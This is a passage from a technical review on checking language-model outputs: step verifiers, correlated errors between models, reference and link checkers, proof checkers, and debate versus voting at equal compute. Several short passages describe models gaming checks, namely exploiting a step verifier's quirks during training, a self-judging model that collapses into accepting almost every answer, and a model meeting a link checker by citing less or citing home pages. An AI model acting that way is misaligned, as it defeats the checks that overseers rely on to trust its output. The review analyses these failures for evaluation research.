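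| Verifier | GSM8K: *e* | GSM8K: *c* | Omni-MATH: *e* | Omni-MATH: *c* | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted | 88.9% | 97.9% | 74.8% | 91.7% | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 70.0% | 91.2% | 45.2% | 65.6% | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted (vote of eight) | 64.3% | 89.6% | 30.7% | 61.8% | 52.7 |
| Step verifier trained on human labels | 53.1% | 95.3% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on automatic labels | 32.4% | 91.7% | 14.2% | 73.0% | 31.5 |

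The trained step verifiers did worse than GPT-4o and far worse than o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. A verifier that rejects a faulty solution but points to the wrong step also counts as missing the error, so *e* gives only an upper limit on the false-acceptance rate. On Omni-MATH, this limit is 55% for GPT-4o and 25% for o1-mini. If 60% of solutions were sound, at least 64% of those accepted by GPT-4o would be sound, and at least 85% of those accepted by o1-mini.

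Math-Shepherd's poor results may come from its labels. Its developers estimated whether a step was correct by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often the final answer was right. A wrong step can still lead to a right answer, and often does on hard problems. The estimate also depends on which model writes the continuations. Zheng and colleagues trained their own step verifier on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues, and it outperformed all five openly available step verifiers they tested.

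These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose trained verifier did better than a prompted model. But that prompted model was the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, and the verifier judged solutions from the same model that had written its training examples. The ProcessBench solutions came from twelve models. A trained verifier may work well on one generator and badly on another, so it needs testing on the generator whose answers it will check.

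Good step labels still matter in 2026. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best verifier on ProcessBench was trained on a large additional set of step labels, while one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

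Much less of this research concerns factual text. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that work on step verifiers has concentrated on formal reasoning, and trains one that also judges whether retrieved passages support each step. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) scores medical notes step by step. In one example, invented treatments, symptoms and referrals all scored below 0.03, while every step in the best note scored above 0.5. Neither paper shows that a trained verifier can recognise an invented reference.

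### Different models, same mistakes

Using a different model as the verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes than the model that wrote the answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

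Models from the same company agreed more on wrong answers, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because where the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer would count as sharing a mistake. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which would still be a problem for a verifier because it would favour the same ones.

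Suppose a second model checks the first by answering each four-option question itself and accepting the first model's answer if the two answers match. Both models are right 60% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, the checker would be wrong on 40% of the questions that the first model missed, and a third of those times it would choose the same wrong option. It would accept 13% of the first model's wrong answers (its false-acceptance rate), and 87% of the answers it accepted would be right.

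Suppose instead that the checker is wrong on 70% of the questions the first model missed, and that it chooses the same wrong option in 60% of those shared errors, as in the data from Kim and colleagues. The false-acceptance rate rises to 42%, and only 74% of accepted answers are right, although the checker is no less accurate overall.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy:

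κ = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Here *o* is how often two models agree, weighted by the probability each assigns to its answers, and *e* is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy. When κ is zero, the models agree no more than expected by chance. Among 130 models, κ rose with capability, even though the team compared each model only with models from other developers.

Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

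These scores also give a rough lower limit on false acceptance. If the smaller Qwen model was also right 41% of the time in free text, then 59 of every 100 answers were wrong, and the judge must have passed at least 30 of those, or about half. On the same assumption, it must have passed at least 16 of Llama's 49 wrong answers, or about a third.

A verifier from another company is therefore not necessarily an independent check. An evaluator should measure how often it accepts wrong answers from the model it will check. Neither study tested trained verifiers, which may learn from their labels to catch some shared mistakes. But trained verifiers often start out similar to the generator. Cobbe and colleagues built each verifier from a copy of the generator because this worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model.

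### When checking is easier than solving

Supporters of verifiers reply that checking an answer can be easier than producing it, so a model may catch mistakes it would make itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports some support for this in advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions to open-ended problems and then checked their own steps. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly.

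That comparison is less favourable than it sounds. A model that calls every step correct would get the same figure for both, so a higher figure for checking suggests that the model can tell some correct steps from wrong ones. But if most steps are wrong, a model could also get a higher figure by rejecting every step. Separate accuracy rates for correct and wrong steps would show whether this had happened.

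The advantage also depends on problem difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on medium problems, better solvers were consistently better checkers. On hard problems, somewhat better solvers were not noticeably better checkers, and reliable checking seemed to require strong solving ability. On easy problems, strong models with similar solving ability differed widely as checkers. An evaluator therefore can't choose a verifier by its benchmark scores alone.

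Earlier work had found that models were no better at checking facts than at producing them on one set of general-knowledge questions. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found a robust advantage for checking, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. A verifier might therefore recognise some papers whose details the generator can't recall, but not papers it has never encountered.

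Checking each step as the model writes it can in principle help much more than checking finished answers. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that a learned step verifier can turn a weak generator into a highly accurate one under certain conditions, including that the generator can always continue correctly from a correct beginning.

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the generator gets each one right half the time. Without a verifier, it gets about 0.1% of solutions completely right. With a perfect verifier and up to ten attempts per step, it gets 99% right. But if the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 30% of incorrect ones, only 75% of accepted steps are correct. False acceptances compound across the ten steps just as the generator's own errors do, so only about 6% of solutions (0.75¹⁰) are completely right.

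### Separate verifiers after reasoning models

Reasoning models now do much of this checking themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the methods used to train them, describes the work of Cobbe and colleagues as a forerunner. Developers still generate many solutions and score them, but they use the scores in training to make successful reasoning more likely, which reduces the need to select among answers when someone uses the model.

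In mathematics and programming, an answer key or running the code can provide the score without a learned verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that this removed a judge that models could game and people could not easily inspect, and that step verifiers bring back both problems. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step verifier's scores can exploit the verifier's quirks without reasoning any better. This is a more serious form of the problem that Cobbe and colleagues saw with more than 400 solutions, because training pushes the model towards answers that fool the verifier.

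Training one model both to answer and to judge its own answers creates another risk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a collapse in which the model outputs "Yes" for almost every answer it judges. The model tends to be overconfident about the answers it produces most easily, and it can raise its reward by judging more leniently instead of answering better. In the acceptance formula, *t* and *f* both approach 1, so *P* falls to *a* and the check has no effect.

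*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) uses reference solutions to train a model to criticise attempts. A model that can't reliably find the flaws in an attempt on its own can often find them when it also has the reference, so the researchers train it to give the same criticism without one. This improved the results of repeated checking and revising, so learned verification can still help. But the benefit may shrink as models improve. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that the gap between a model's ability to check answers and its ability to generate them narrows as it absorbs the evaluation signal in training.

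The gains reported between 2021 and 2024 are a poor guide to what a separate verifier would add to a current reasoning model, because those verifiers mostly selected among answers from models that did little checking of their own. A reasoning model's remaining errors are the ones its own checks missed, and a similar verifier may miss them too. To find out, an evaluator has to measure how often the verifier accepts the reasoning model's final wrong answers. A false-acceptance rate measured on planted mistakes or a weaker model's errors will probably be too low.

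## Checking answers against databases, calculators and code

An external check can catch errors that a second language model would share. In 2026 tests, database lookups raised the share of fully correct bibliography entries from about half to more than three-quarters, and a link checker removed most dead and invented links. Flaws in both tests probably make the tools look better than they are. An external check also catches only the errors it tests for. A working link can lead to an irrelevant page, and a program can run without errors while solving the wrong problem.

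### What an outside source adds

A fact that the model never learned, such as the journal a paper appeared in, has to come from a source like the publisher's record, because more reasoning or a second review can't supply it.

Checking an answer can also be easier than searching for information before writing it. Kamoi and colleagues note that a draft sometimes helps to find information that would otherwise be hard to find. For example, someone who wants papers on sleep and memory has to search by topic and sift the results. Once a model proposes a title, software can search for that exact title, and finding nothing is evidence that the paper doesn't exist.

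### Looking up a reference

A typical check of one reference has five steps:

1. Split the reference into fields, such as title, authors, journal, year and identifier.
2. Fetch the record registered under the identifier, if there is one.
3. Compare the title and authors with that record, ignoring harmless differences such as capital letters and initials.
4. If there is no identifier, or it leads to another paper, search for the title in several databases.
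5. Classify the result.

| Identifier leads to | Title search finds | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The cited paper | (not needed) | The work exists, and the other details still need checking |
| Another paper | The cited paper | Real work, wrong identifier |
| Another paper or nothing | The same title by other authors | Real title, wrong authors |
| Another paper or nothing | Nothing | Possibly invented, or missing from the databases |

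*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents CiteTracer, a program that checks references. It looks in its own store of confirmed references, follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly databases and then searches the web, stopping as soon as the evidence confirms the reference. It can return a verdict of "potential" when the evidence doesn't settle the matter, for example when no database records the page numbers.

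Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references, many of which they had altered in one field. It classified 97.6% correctly, compared with 87.9% for GPT-5.5 and 83.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of CiteTracer's lead over GPT-5.5 came from the "potential" class. In 180 of those references, they had invented a detail that no database could contradict. GPT-5.5 called most of these hallucinated, which counted as a mistake even though the details were invented. Without the "potential" class, CiteTracer's score is 97.2% and GPT-5.5's is 95.3%.

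CiteTracer passed only 2 of the 1,156 hallucinated references as real, but it also flagged 34 of the 1,023 correct ones (3.3%) as hallucinated. These false alarms matter more in practice than in the test, where nearly half of the references were wrong. If 10 references in 1,000 are invented and the program catches all 10, it will also flag about 33 correct ones, so only 23% of its warnings will be right. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend that a person check every flagged reference before an editor acts on it.

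CiteTracer also checked 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. It flagged 97.1% and passed none as real. But the conference chairs had already caught all of these fabrications, so the result doesn't show how CiteTracer handles ones that are harder to spot.

### Telling a dead link from an invented one

A dead link is weak evidence that a model invented the address, because real web pages often disappear. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study that sampled 27.3 million web addresses and found about 65% of them dead in 2023.

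The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, helps to separate the two cases. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, released a small program that uses it. The program, *urlhealth*, requests the page and returns one of four verdicts:

| Response from the site | Copy in the Wayback Machine | Verdict |
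|---|---|---|
| The page loads | (not checked) | Live |
| "Not found" error | Yes | Dead |
| "Not found" error | No | Likely hallucinated |
| Anything else, such as a blocked request | (not checked) | Unknown |

A saved copy is good evidence that the page once existed, but a missing copy is weaker evidence that the model invented it, because the archive lacks many real pages.

Rao and colleagues describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, partly because they did not count links that returned "access denied" as failures. But when they opened a sample of these links in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so this choice hides very few failures. Gaps in the archive can raise the reported rates by making dead pages look invented. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower than the reported ones.

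### Invented links from models with web search

Rao and colleagues first examined answers from ten systems to 100 research questions. All ten could search the web. A link was "non-resolving" if it returned an error other than "access denied" or didn't respond, and "invented" if the Wayback Machine also had no copy. These are five of the systems:

| System | Links | Non-resolving | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
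| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

All ten models produced some invented links, at rates from 3.0% to 13.3%, so web search did not eliminate the problem for the 2024 models or their successors.

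None of the roughly 34 GPT-4o links that failed to resolve had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model wrote the addresses without taking them from search results. Alternatively, the links may have differed slightly from the archived addresses, for example by an added tracking code, which could make a real page look as if it had never existed.

The study also reports that "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invent links more often than ordinary search models (10.7% against 4.8%). That result reflects one product, Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

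### Giving a model a link checker

Next, Rao and colleagues let three newer models call *urlhealth* while answering 435 questions written by experts. The models could check their links and replace bad ones over several rounds.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving links without the checker | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Non-resolving links with the checker, as reported | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
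| Dead or likely hallucinated, as a share of all links proposed | 0.5% | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Unknown, as a share of all links proposed | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Links per question in an earlier, larger measurement | 28.3 | 10.7 | 46.4 |
| Links per question with the checker | 18.4 | 9.7 | 11.1 |

GPT-5.1's results seem to contradict each other. 0.6% of its links were non-resolving, but 1.8% were likely hallucinated and another 0.6% were dead pages, for a total of 2.4%. Every invented link is also non-resolving, so the non-resolving share can't be smaller than the hallucinated share if both describe the same links.

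The two rates probably describe different sets of links. In their appendix, Rao and colleagues give 0.6% as the rate "in final responses", whereas the 1.8% is a share of all the links the model proposed. If so, GPT-5.1 proposed about 87 invented links and dropped most of them after checking. The paper doesn't say this, and the explanation fits Claude less well, because its final rate is higher than its rate for proposed links. If GPT-5.1 had kept every bad link, its rate would be 2.4%, which is still far below 16.0% but not below 1%.

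The unknown links also make the final rates look too low. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links from the earlier measurement in a real browser and found 11% of them dead. Applying each model's dead-link rate from that sample adds 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to the table's figures, which puts all three models above 2% of proposed links. The rates without the checker would also rise by about two points, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the reported 6-fold to 79-fold reductions.

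The fall in links per question may come mostly from a change in counting. The earlier links came from the lists of pages that the search tools returned, not from the written answers, and a search tool can return 40 pages when the answer cites only ten. The models might also have met the checker's standard by citing less, which would be a loss of coverage. If the rates without the checker came from the search tools' lists too, they are not quite comparable with the rates with the checker.

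The study had no condition in which the models got the same extra rounds without a checker, so some of the improvement could come from the extra rounds. It also didn't test whether the new links supported the text, and a model could pass a link checker by citing a journal's home page.

A checker helps only if the model acts on its results. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had flagged. In the end, 7.5% of its links were not live, and 48 invented links survived up to 14 rounds of correction. Software that deletes flagged links would avoid this problem but leave some claims without a source.

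### Correcting bibliography entries

A link checker can't detect wrong authors or page numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested those details on 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author, and asked for a full bibliography entry. All three models could search the web. This was a cleaner test of search than the one by Xu and colleagues, who switched on search and reasoning together, but it didn't test the models without search.

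The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were fully correct. Field accuracy fell from 92.7% for highly cited papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though the models searched for almost all of the recent ones. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that a model often finds the right paper and then fills in its details from memory.

The scoring compared only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to match lowers accuracy on the author field from 90.7% to 79.6%, so fewer entries would be fully correct.

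The program clibib was built to correct errors in bibliography entries. It fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. It was tested in two versions. In the one-stage version, the model searched the web, called clibib and wrote the entry. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote an entry without clibib, then software fetched the database record and the model merged the two.

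| Model | Fields correct without clibib | One stage | Two stages | Correct fields damaged, one stage | Correct fields damaged, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.9% | not tested | 94.9% | not tested | 1.0% |

With two stages, the share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The revision fixed 52.3% of wrong fields and damaged 0.8% of correct ones, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Given the models' initial accuracy, any ratio above 5.1 to 1 would have raised the score. GPT-4's unaided reviews of its own mathematics fell short of the ratio they needed and lowered its score.

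The one-stage version damaged 4.8% of correct fields. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to separating the search from the revision, but the two versions also found papers differently. The two-stage software looked up each paper by the link or DOI in the benchmark's own records, while the one-stage model had to find the paper itself. The one-stage model also wrote every entry from scratch, so some of the "damage" may be ordinary variation between runs.

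Someone who already has the DOI may not need a language model for this job. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't score the database records on their own, the obvious comparison. They cite a study by Szeider in which entries exported from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, were perfect for 82.7% of 104 papers, compared with 28.2% when a model wrote them from web searches.

### When the tool under test also helps to write the answer key

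Rao and Callison-Burch also used clibib to build much of their answer key. This is a confound, because any mistake in the databases then appears in both the key and the corrected entries, and the scoring counts it as correct.

A test whose answer key is copied from a database can rank a less accurate system above a more accurate one. If 4% of the database's fields are wrong, a model that gets every field right scores 96%, while a tool that copies the database scores 100% even though only 96% of its fields are true.

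The CiteTracer test has a similar problem. Li and colleagues took their correct records from databases that the program searches. The contents of those databases also affected whether an invented page number counted as "hallucinated" or "potential".

Rao and Callison-Burch tried to rule out circularity by comparing subjects. They had checked the answer key against DBLP for artificial intelligence and quantum computing, and against PubMed for medicine, but had no second source for materials science. They argue that if circularity inflated the gains, materials science should have gained most. But the share of fully correct entries rose by 13.4 points there, compared with 32.2 points in the other three subjects.

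This evidence is weaker than it seems because only about half of the papers in the three "checked" subjects had a second source. DBLP had 22 of the 250 quantum computing papers, and PubMed had 148 of the 250 medical ones. Materials science entries also started out more accurate than average, which left less to correct. A better test would use only the papers with a second source and score them against that source alone.

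DOI accuracy rose by 14.9 points, but this gain was partly built into the design. The answer key's DOIs came from OpenAlex, an index of research papers, and the two-stage lookup started from a link or DOI in the same index.

Still, circularity can't explain the whole gain, because about 60% of the original errors were missing values, and leaving out a paper's page numbers is an error whichever database supplied the answer key. The lookup almost certainly helped, but the 27-point rise in fully correct entries may overstate the improvement. Comparing a random sample of the corrected entries with the publishers' pages would show by how much.

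### Calculators and running code

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) tested web search and code as checks on models from early 2023. The model drafted an answer, used a tool, wrote a critique based on the result and revised the draft. For mathematics, each draft was a Python program, and the tool ran it and returned the result or an error message. To see how much the tool helped, Gou and colleagues also had the model write critiques without the tool's output.

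The table shows ChatGPT's results. The mathematics scores are percentages of correct answers. The last row is the average score on three sets of factual questions, measured from 0 to 100 by word overlap with an accepted answer.

| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
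| TabMWP (problems about tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Factual questions | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |

In mathematics, most of the improvement did not depend on the tool. On GSM8K, feedback from running the code added only 1.2 points, or about 16 of the 1,319 test problems, which could be chance. Some of the remaining improvement may come from extra attempts, because the model could revise its program up to four times, stopping when the result no longer changed. The feedback mattered more for an older model, text-davinci-003. Revising without feedback lowered its GSM8K score from 70.1% to 68.3%, while revising with feedback raised it to 72.2%.

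Search made much more difference on factual questions. In a fair test, the model has the same information when it first answers as when it checks, and Gou and colleagues included a test in which ChatGPT searched before answering. Checking with search still raised its average score from 61.6 to 68.0.

Gou and colleagues also report results for a version that used oracle labels to revise only the wrong answers. It gained 11.4 points on GSM8K, twice as much as the realistic version, which had no such labels.

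Code can still be useful in mathematics, even though code feedback had a weak effect. ChatGPT had already used code to get its first answers, by writing programs that software then ran to produce a number. It scored 72.5% when it wrote a program, compared with 27.9% when it had to answer directly. Part of that gain probably comes from setting out the steps rather than from exact arithmetic. Even so, a calculator seems to help more when it produces the answer than when it only checks one.

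Running a program can't reveal a mistake in the plan behind it. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a program that wrongly subtracts the five small ones runs without error and prints 185. Tests with known outputs can catch some of these mistakes, but only in the cases they cover, as Stroebl and colleagues found.

### Formal proof checkers

A proof checker is much stricter. The user writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results. Flawed logic was the most common failure in the olympiad proofs that Petrov and colleagues graded, and a proof checker would reject it however convincing it sounded. Unless the checker has a bug, its false-acceptance rate for the formal statement is zero.

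Formal proofs used to take experts so long to write that few people could use this check. Models can now write them faster. Anthropic reports that its newest model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the user intended. Suppose someone asks whether two different whole numbers can have a difference of zero. The correct answer is no, but in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If the formal statement uses natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof that the answer is yes. Contradictory assumptions are just as dangerous, because anything can be proved from them. A model that translates the problem as well as proving it can make either mistake.

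Someone who understands the problem should therefore read the formal statement and settle its wording before the model starts, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The evaluator should also confirm that the proof adds no new axioms and contains none of the placeholders that Lean allows for unfinished steps. The share of problems that the model stated and proved formally is also worth reporting, because a perfect check on a tenth of the questions leaves the rest unchecked.

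### Whether a real source supports the claim

Checking references has a similar limit. Whether the work exists is only the first of the four tests for a reference, and a paper can be real, correctly described and irrelevant. CiteTracer, *urlhealth* and clibib don't test whether a source supports the claim. That requires reading the source and judging what it says, so the check usually depends on a language model again, though one that has been given the source text.

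BibAgent had the best 2026 result that Rao and colleagues describe for such a system. Its developers tested it on 6,350 expert-validated miscitations from 254 fields. It was almost always right when it could read the cited paper, but its accuracy fell to 66–80% when the paper was behind a paywall. If 40% of the sources in a reference list were behind paywalls, roughly one verdict in nine would be wrong, even if BibAgent made no mistakes on the rest.

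Testing whether citations support their claims can also hide invented references. Suppose a model gives 100 links, of which 13 are invented and 60 support their claims. An evaluator who leaves out the 13 because they don't open will report that 69% of citations support the text (60 of 87), when the true figure is 60%. Evaluators should therefore check first whether each link exists, and keep those that fail in the total.

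A citation that supports a claim doesn't show that the model got the claim from that source. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wallat and colleagues, who found that when a model was given retrieved documents, up to 57% of its citations were added after it had answered from memory, because a document happened to match. A reader can still use such a citation to check the claim.

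## Making the comparison fair and large enough

A defence can seem to reduce errors because the model answered fewer questions, used more computation or was graded by a lenient judge. When evaluators gave simple voting the same amount of computation, most of the reported advantage of verifiers and debate shrank or disappeared. Many studies also provide less evidence than their sample sizes imply, because references in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together.

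### Refusals and shorter lists

A model might give 100 references over ten answers, 20 of them invalid. With a defence, it might give 50, with 5 invalid. The defence would halve the error rate, from 20% to 10%, but leave the user with 45 valid references instead of 80.

| Measure | Without the defence | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, as a share of references given | 20% | 10% |
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
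| Valid references per answer | 8 | 4.5 |
| Valid minus invalid | 60 | 40 |
| Valid minus four times invalid | 0 | 25 |

The last two rows subtract a penalty for each invalid reference. If the penalty is *c*, the totals are 80 − 20*c* and 45 − 5*c*, which are equal when *c* is about 2.3. The defence is worth having only for users who would give up more than about 2.3 valid references to avoid one invalid one. A lawyer filing a brief probably would, but someone starting a literature search might not.

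Yu and colleagues list coverage together with selective risk, the error rate among the answers a system gives. A system can improve either one by worsening the other, so an evaluator has to report both.

A fairer test compares lists of the same length. The evaluator can ask the undefended model for 50 references, or have it drop the 50 it is least sure of from its full list. Dropping 50 at random would leave about 10 invalid references. If the model's own cuts leave only 5, the defence did no better than asking for a shorter list.

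Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) took two precautions against this problem in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a study of small open models. They counted a question as wrong if the system gave no readable answer. For biographies, they measured both the share of checkable claims that a reference article supported and the share of the article's facts that appeared in the biography. Writing less can raise the first share but tends to lower the second.

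### Verifiers against self-consistency at the same cost

Kamoi and colleagues require a comparison with strong alternatives, such as self-consistency, that use a similar amount of computation. A verifier's extra model calls count towards that amount.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, made this comparison for verifiers that write a critique before giving a verdict. They measured cost as

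*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*),

where *S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of critiques per solution and λ the length of a critique relative to a solution. Their trained verifier wrote critiques up to twice as long as the solutions, so with 32 critiques each solution cost 65 times as much as an unchecked one.

With Llama 3.1 8B on competition problems, the verifier matched self-consistency using a quarter as many solutions. Earlier studies had compared the methods this way, and it made verification look efficient. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the critiques, the verifier needed eight times as much computation to match self-consistency. Other models gave similar results:

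| Model | Verifier | Test | Computation to match self-consistency | Largest gain reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained | MATH | 8 times | 3.8%, at 128 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trained | MATH | 64 times | 5.4%, at 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Prompted | MATH | 4 times | 1.7%, at 64 times |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5%, at 16 times |

The gains in the last column are uncertain. The MATH results come from 128 problems, so 3.8% is about five problems. On a set of 64 science questions, Llama 3.3 70B gained 2.5%, or fewer than two questions, while using 256 times the computation.

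Verification was most useful on hard problems. On AIME 2024, an advanced school mathematics contest, the trained verifier scored almost twice as high as self-consistency but used 256 times as much compute. Self-consistency takes a majority vote, which misses the right answer when it is in the minority, as it more often is on hard problems.

The formula counts only the tokens a model writes, although a verifier also has to read each solution. Reading can account for most of the computation when models exchange long texts. In the experiments by Ferreira and colleagues, models that debated wrote about as many tokens as models that voted, but processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. An evaluator should say whether "the same budget" means calls, written tokens, total tokens, time or money.

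### Multi-agent debate against voting

In a test by Huang and colleagues, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than self-consistency. Later studies repeated the comparison on 2024 models.

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. No method significantly beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared a debate among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) matched methods by estimated running time and got a more favourable result for multi-agent reasoning.

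| Study | Model | Test | One step-by-step answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 80.7% | 74.7% | 82.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | MATH | 72.9% | 75.4% | 74.0% |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | 64.3% | 70.0% | 68.7% |

The debate scores for GPT-4o-mini come from Society of Minds, the original and simplest debate method. The comparison on MMLU, where debate scored much lower, is partly unfair because the debate prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, as the prompts in the other two conditions did. GPT-4o-mini scored only 65.3% when asked once without that instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the instruction improved debate.

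Choi and colleagues report averages over seven tests. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.0% with one answer, 69.9% with the best form of debate and 72.4% with a vote, which used a third as many answers as the debate. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 72.1%, 73.8% and 76.9%. However, the vote's lead over debate for Qwen depends on a single arithmetic test. On the other six tests, the best debate and the vote both averaged about 73%.

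Choi and colleagues also offer an explanation, which treats a model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour per answer. Reading another copy's answer adds a ball of that colour. Since all the copies draw from similar urns, the expected share of the right colour stays the same after each round, so debate changes beliefs without improving them on average. This explanation depends on whether models only count the answers they read or can also recognise a better argument. Ferreira and colleagues found that debate corrected more wrong answers than it made right answers wrong, which suggests some recognition, but voting did at least as well with the same budget. Across 23 small models, debate averaged 84.4% on four tests and voting averaged 84.8%.

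Another proposal is to have different models debate. When Zhang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, the best debate method averaged 76.7% over nine benchmarks, while the two models answering alone averaged 72.5%. But a user would choose the better model. GPT-4o-mini's step-by-step scores average 77.0%, so one call to it did as well as the mixed debate. Ferreira and colleagues compared debates by 80 mixed teams with votes by the same models, and debate scored 1.0 point lower (95% interval 0.5 to 1.6).

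The strongest evidence for an advantage at equal compute comes from Wunderlich and colleagues. On 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, in which copies repeatedly merge one another's answers, beat it by 2.7. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so either lead could be chance, although using the same questions for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The researchers also picked the best setting of each method on the questions they used for scoring. This favours debate and mixture-of-agents over self-consistency, which has only one setting to adjust. However, they saw similar patterns on a second benchmark and with a smaller model.

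The same study shows why the comparison should also include a better model. No method raised Llama 3.1 8B above 53%, while the 70B version scored 64.3% with one answer per question and cost less than the most elaborate 8B set-ups.

Other comparisons mostly agree. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) tested seven reasoning strategies under fixed budgets and found that self-consistency with step-by-step prompting was very competitive. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports only a slight average advantage for debate over voting. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), models that revised their own answers without seeing any others did as well as models that debated, so debate experiments also need a control for the extra rounds of revision.

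These tests mostly have one right answer per question, which makes voting easy. For references, the nearest equivalent to voting is to generate several lists and keep the references that recur. This method takes little work to include, but it may favour famous papers, and a model can invent the same paper twice.

### Language models as judges

Many evaluators use a language model to identify wrong claims or references. If that model misses a larger share of the errors in one condition than in another, the difference will look like an effect of the defence.

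Suppose that 30% of references are invalid both with and without a defence. The judge wrongly flags 5% of valid references in both conditions. It catches 90% of the invalid ones without the defence but only 70% with it, perhaps because the defended answers sound more careful. The measured rate of invalid references is then 30.5% without the defence and 24.5% with it, a difference of six percentage points even though the true rate is the same.

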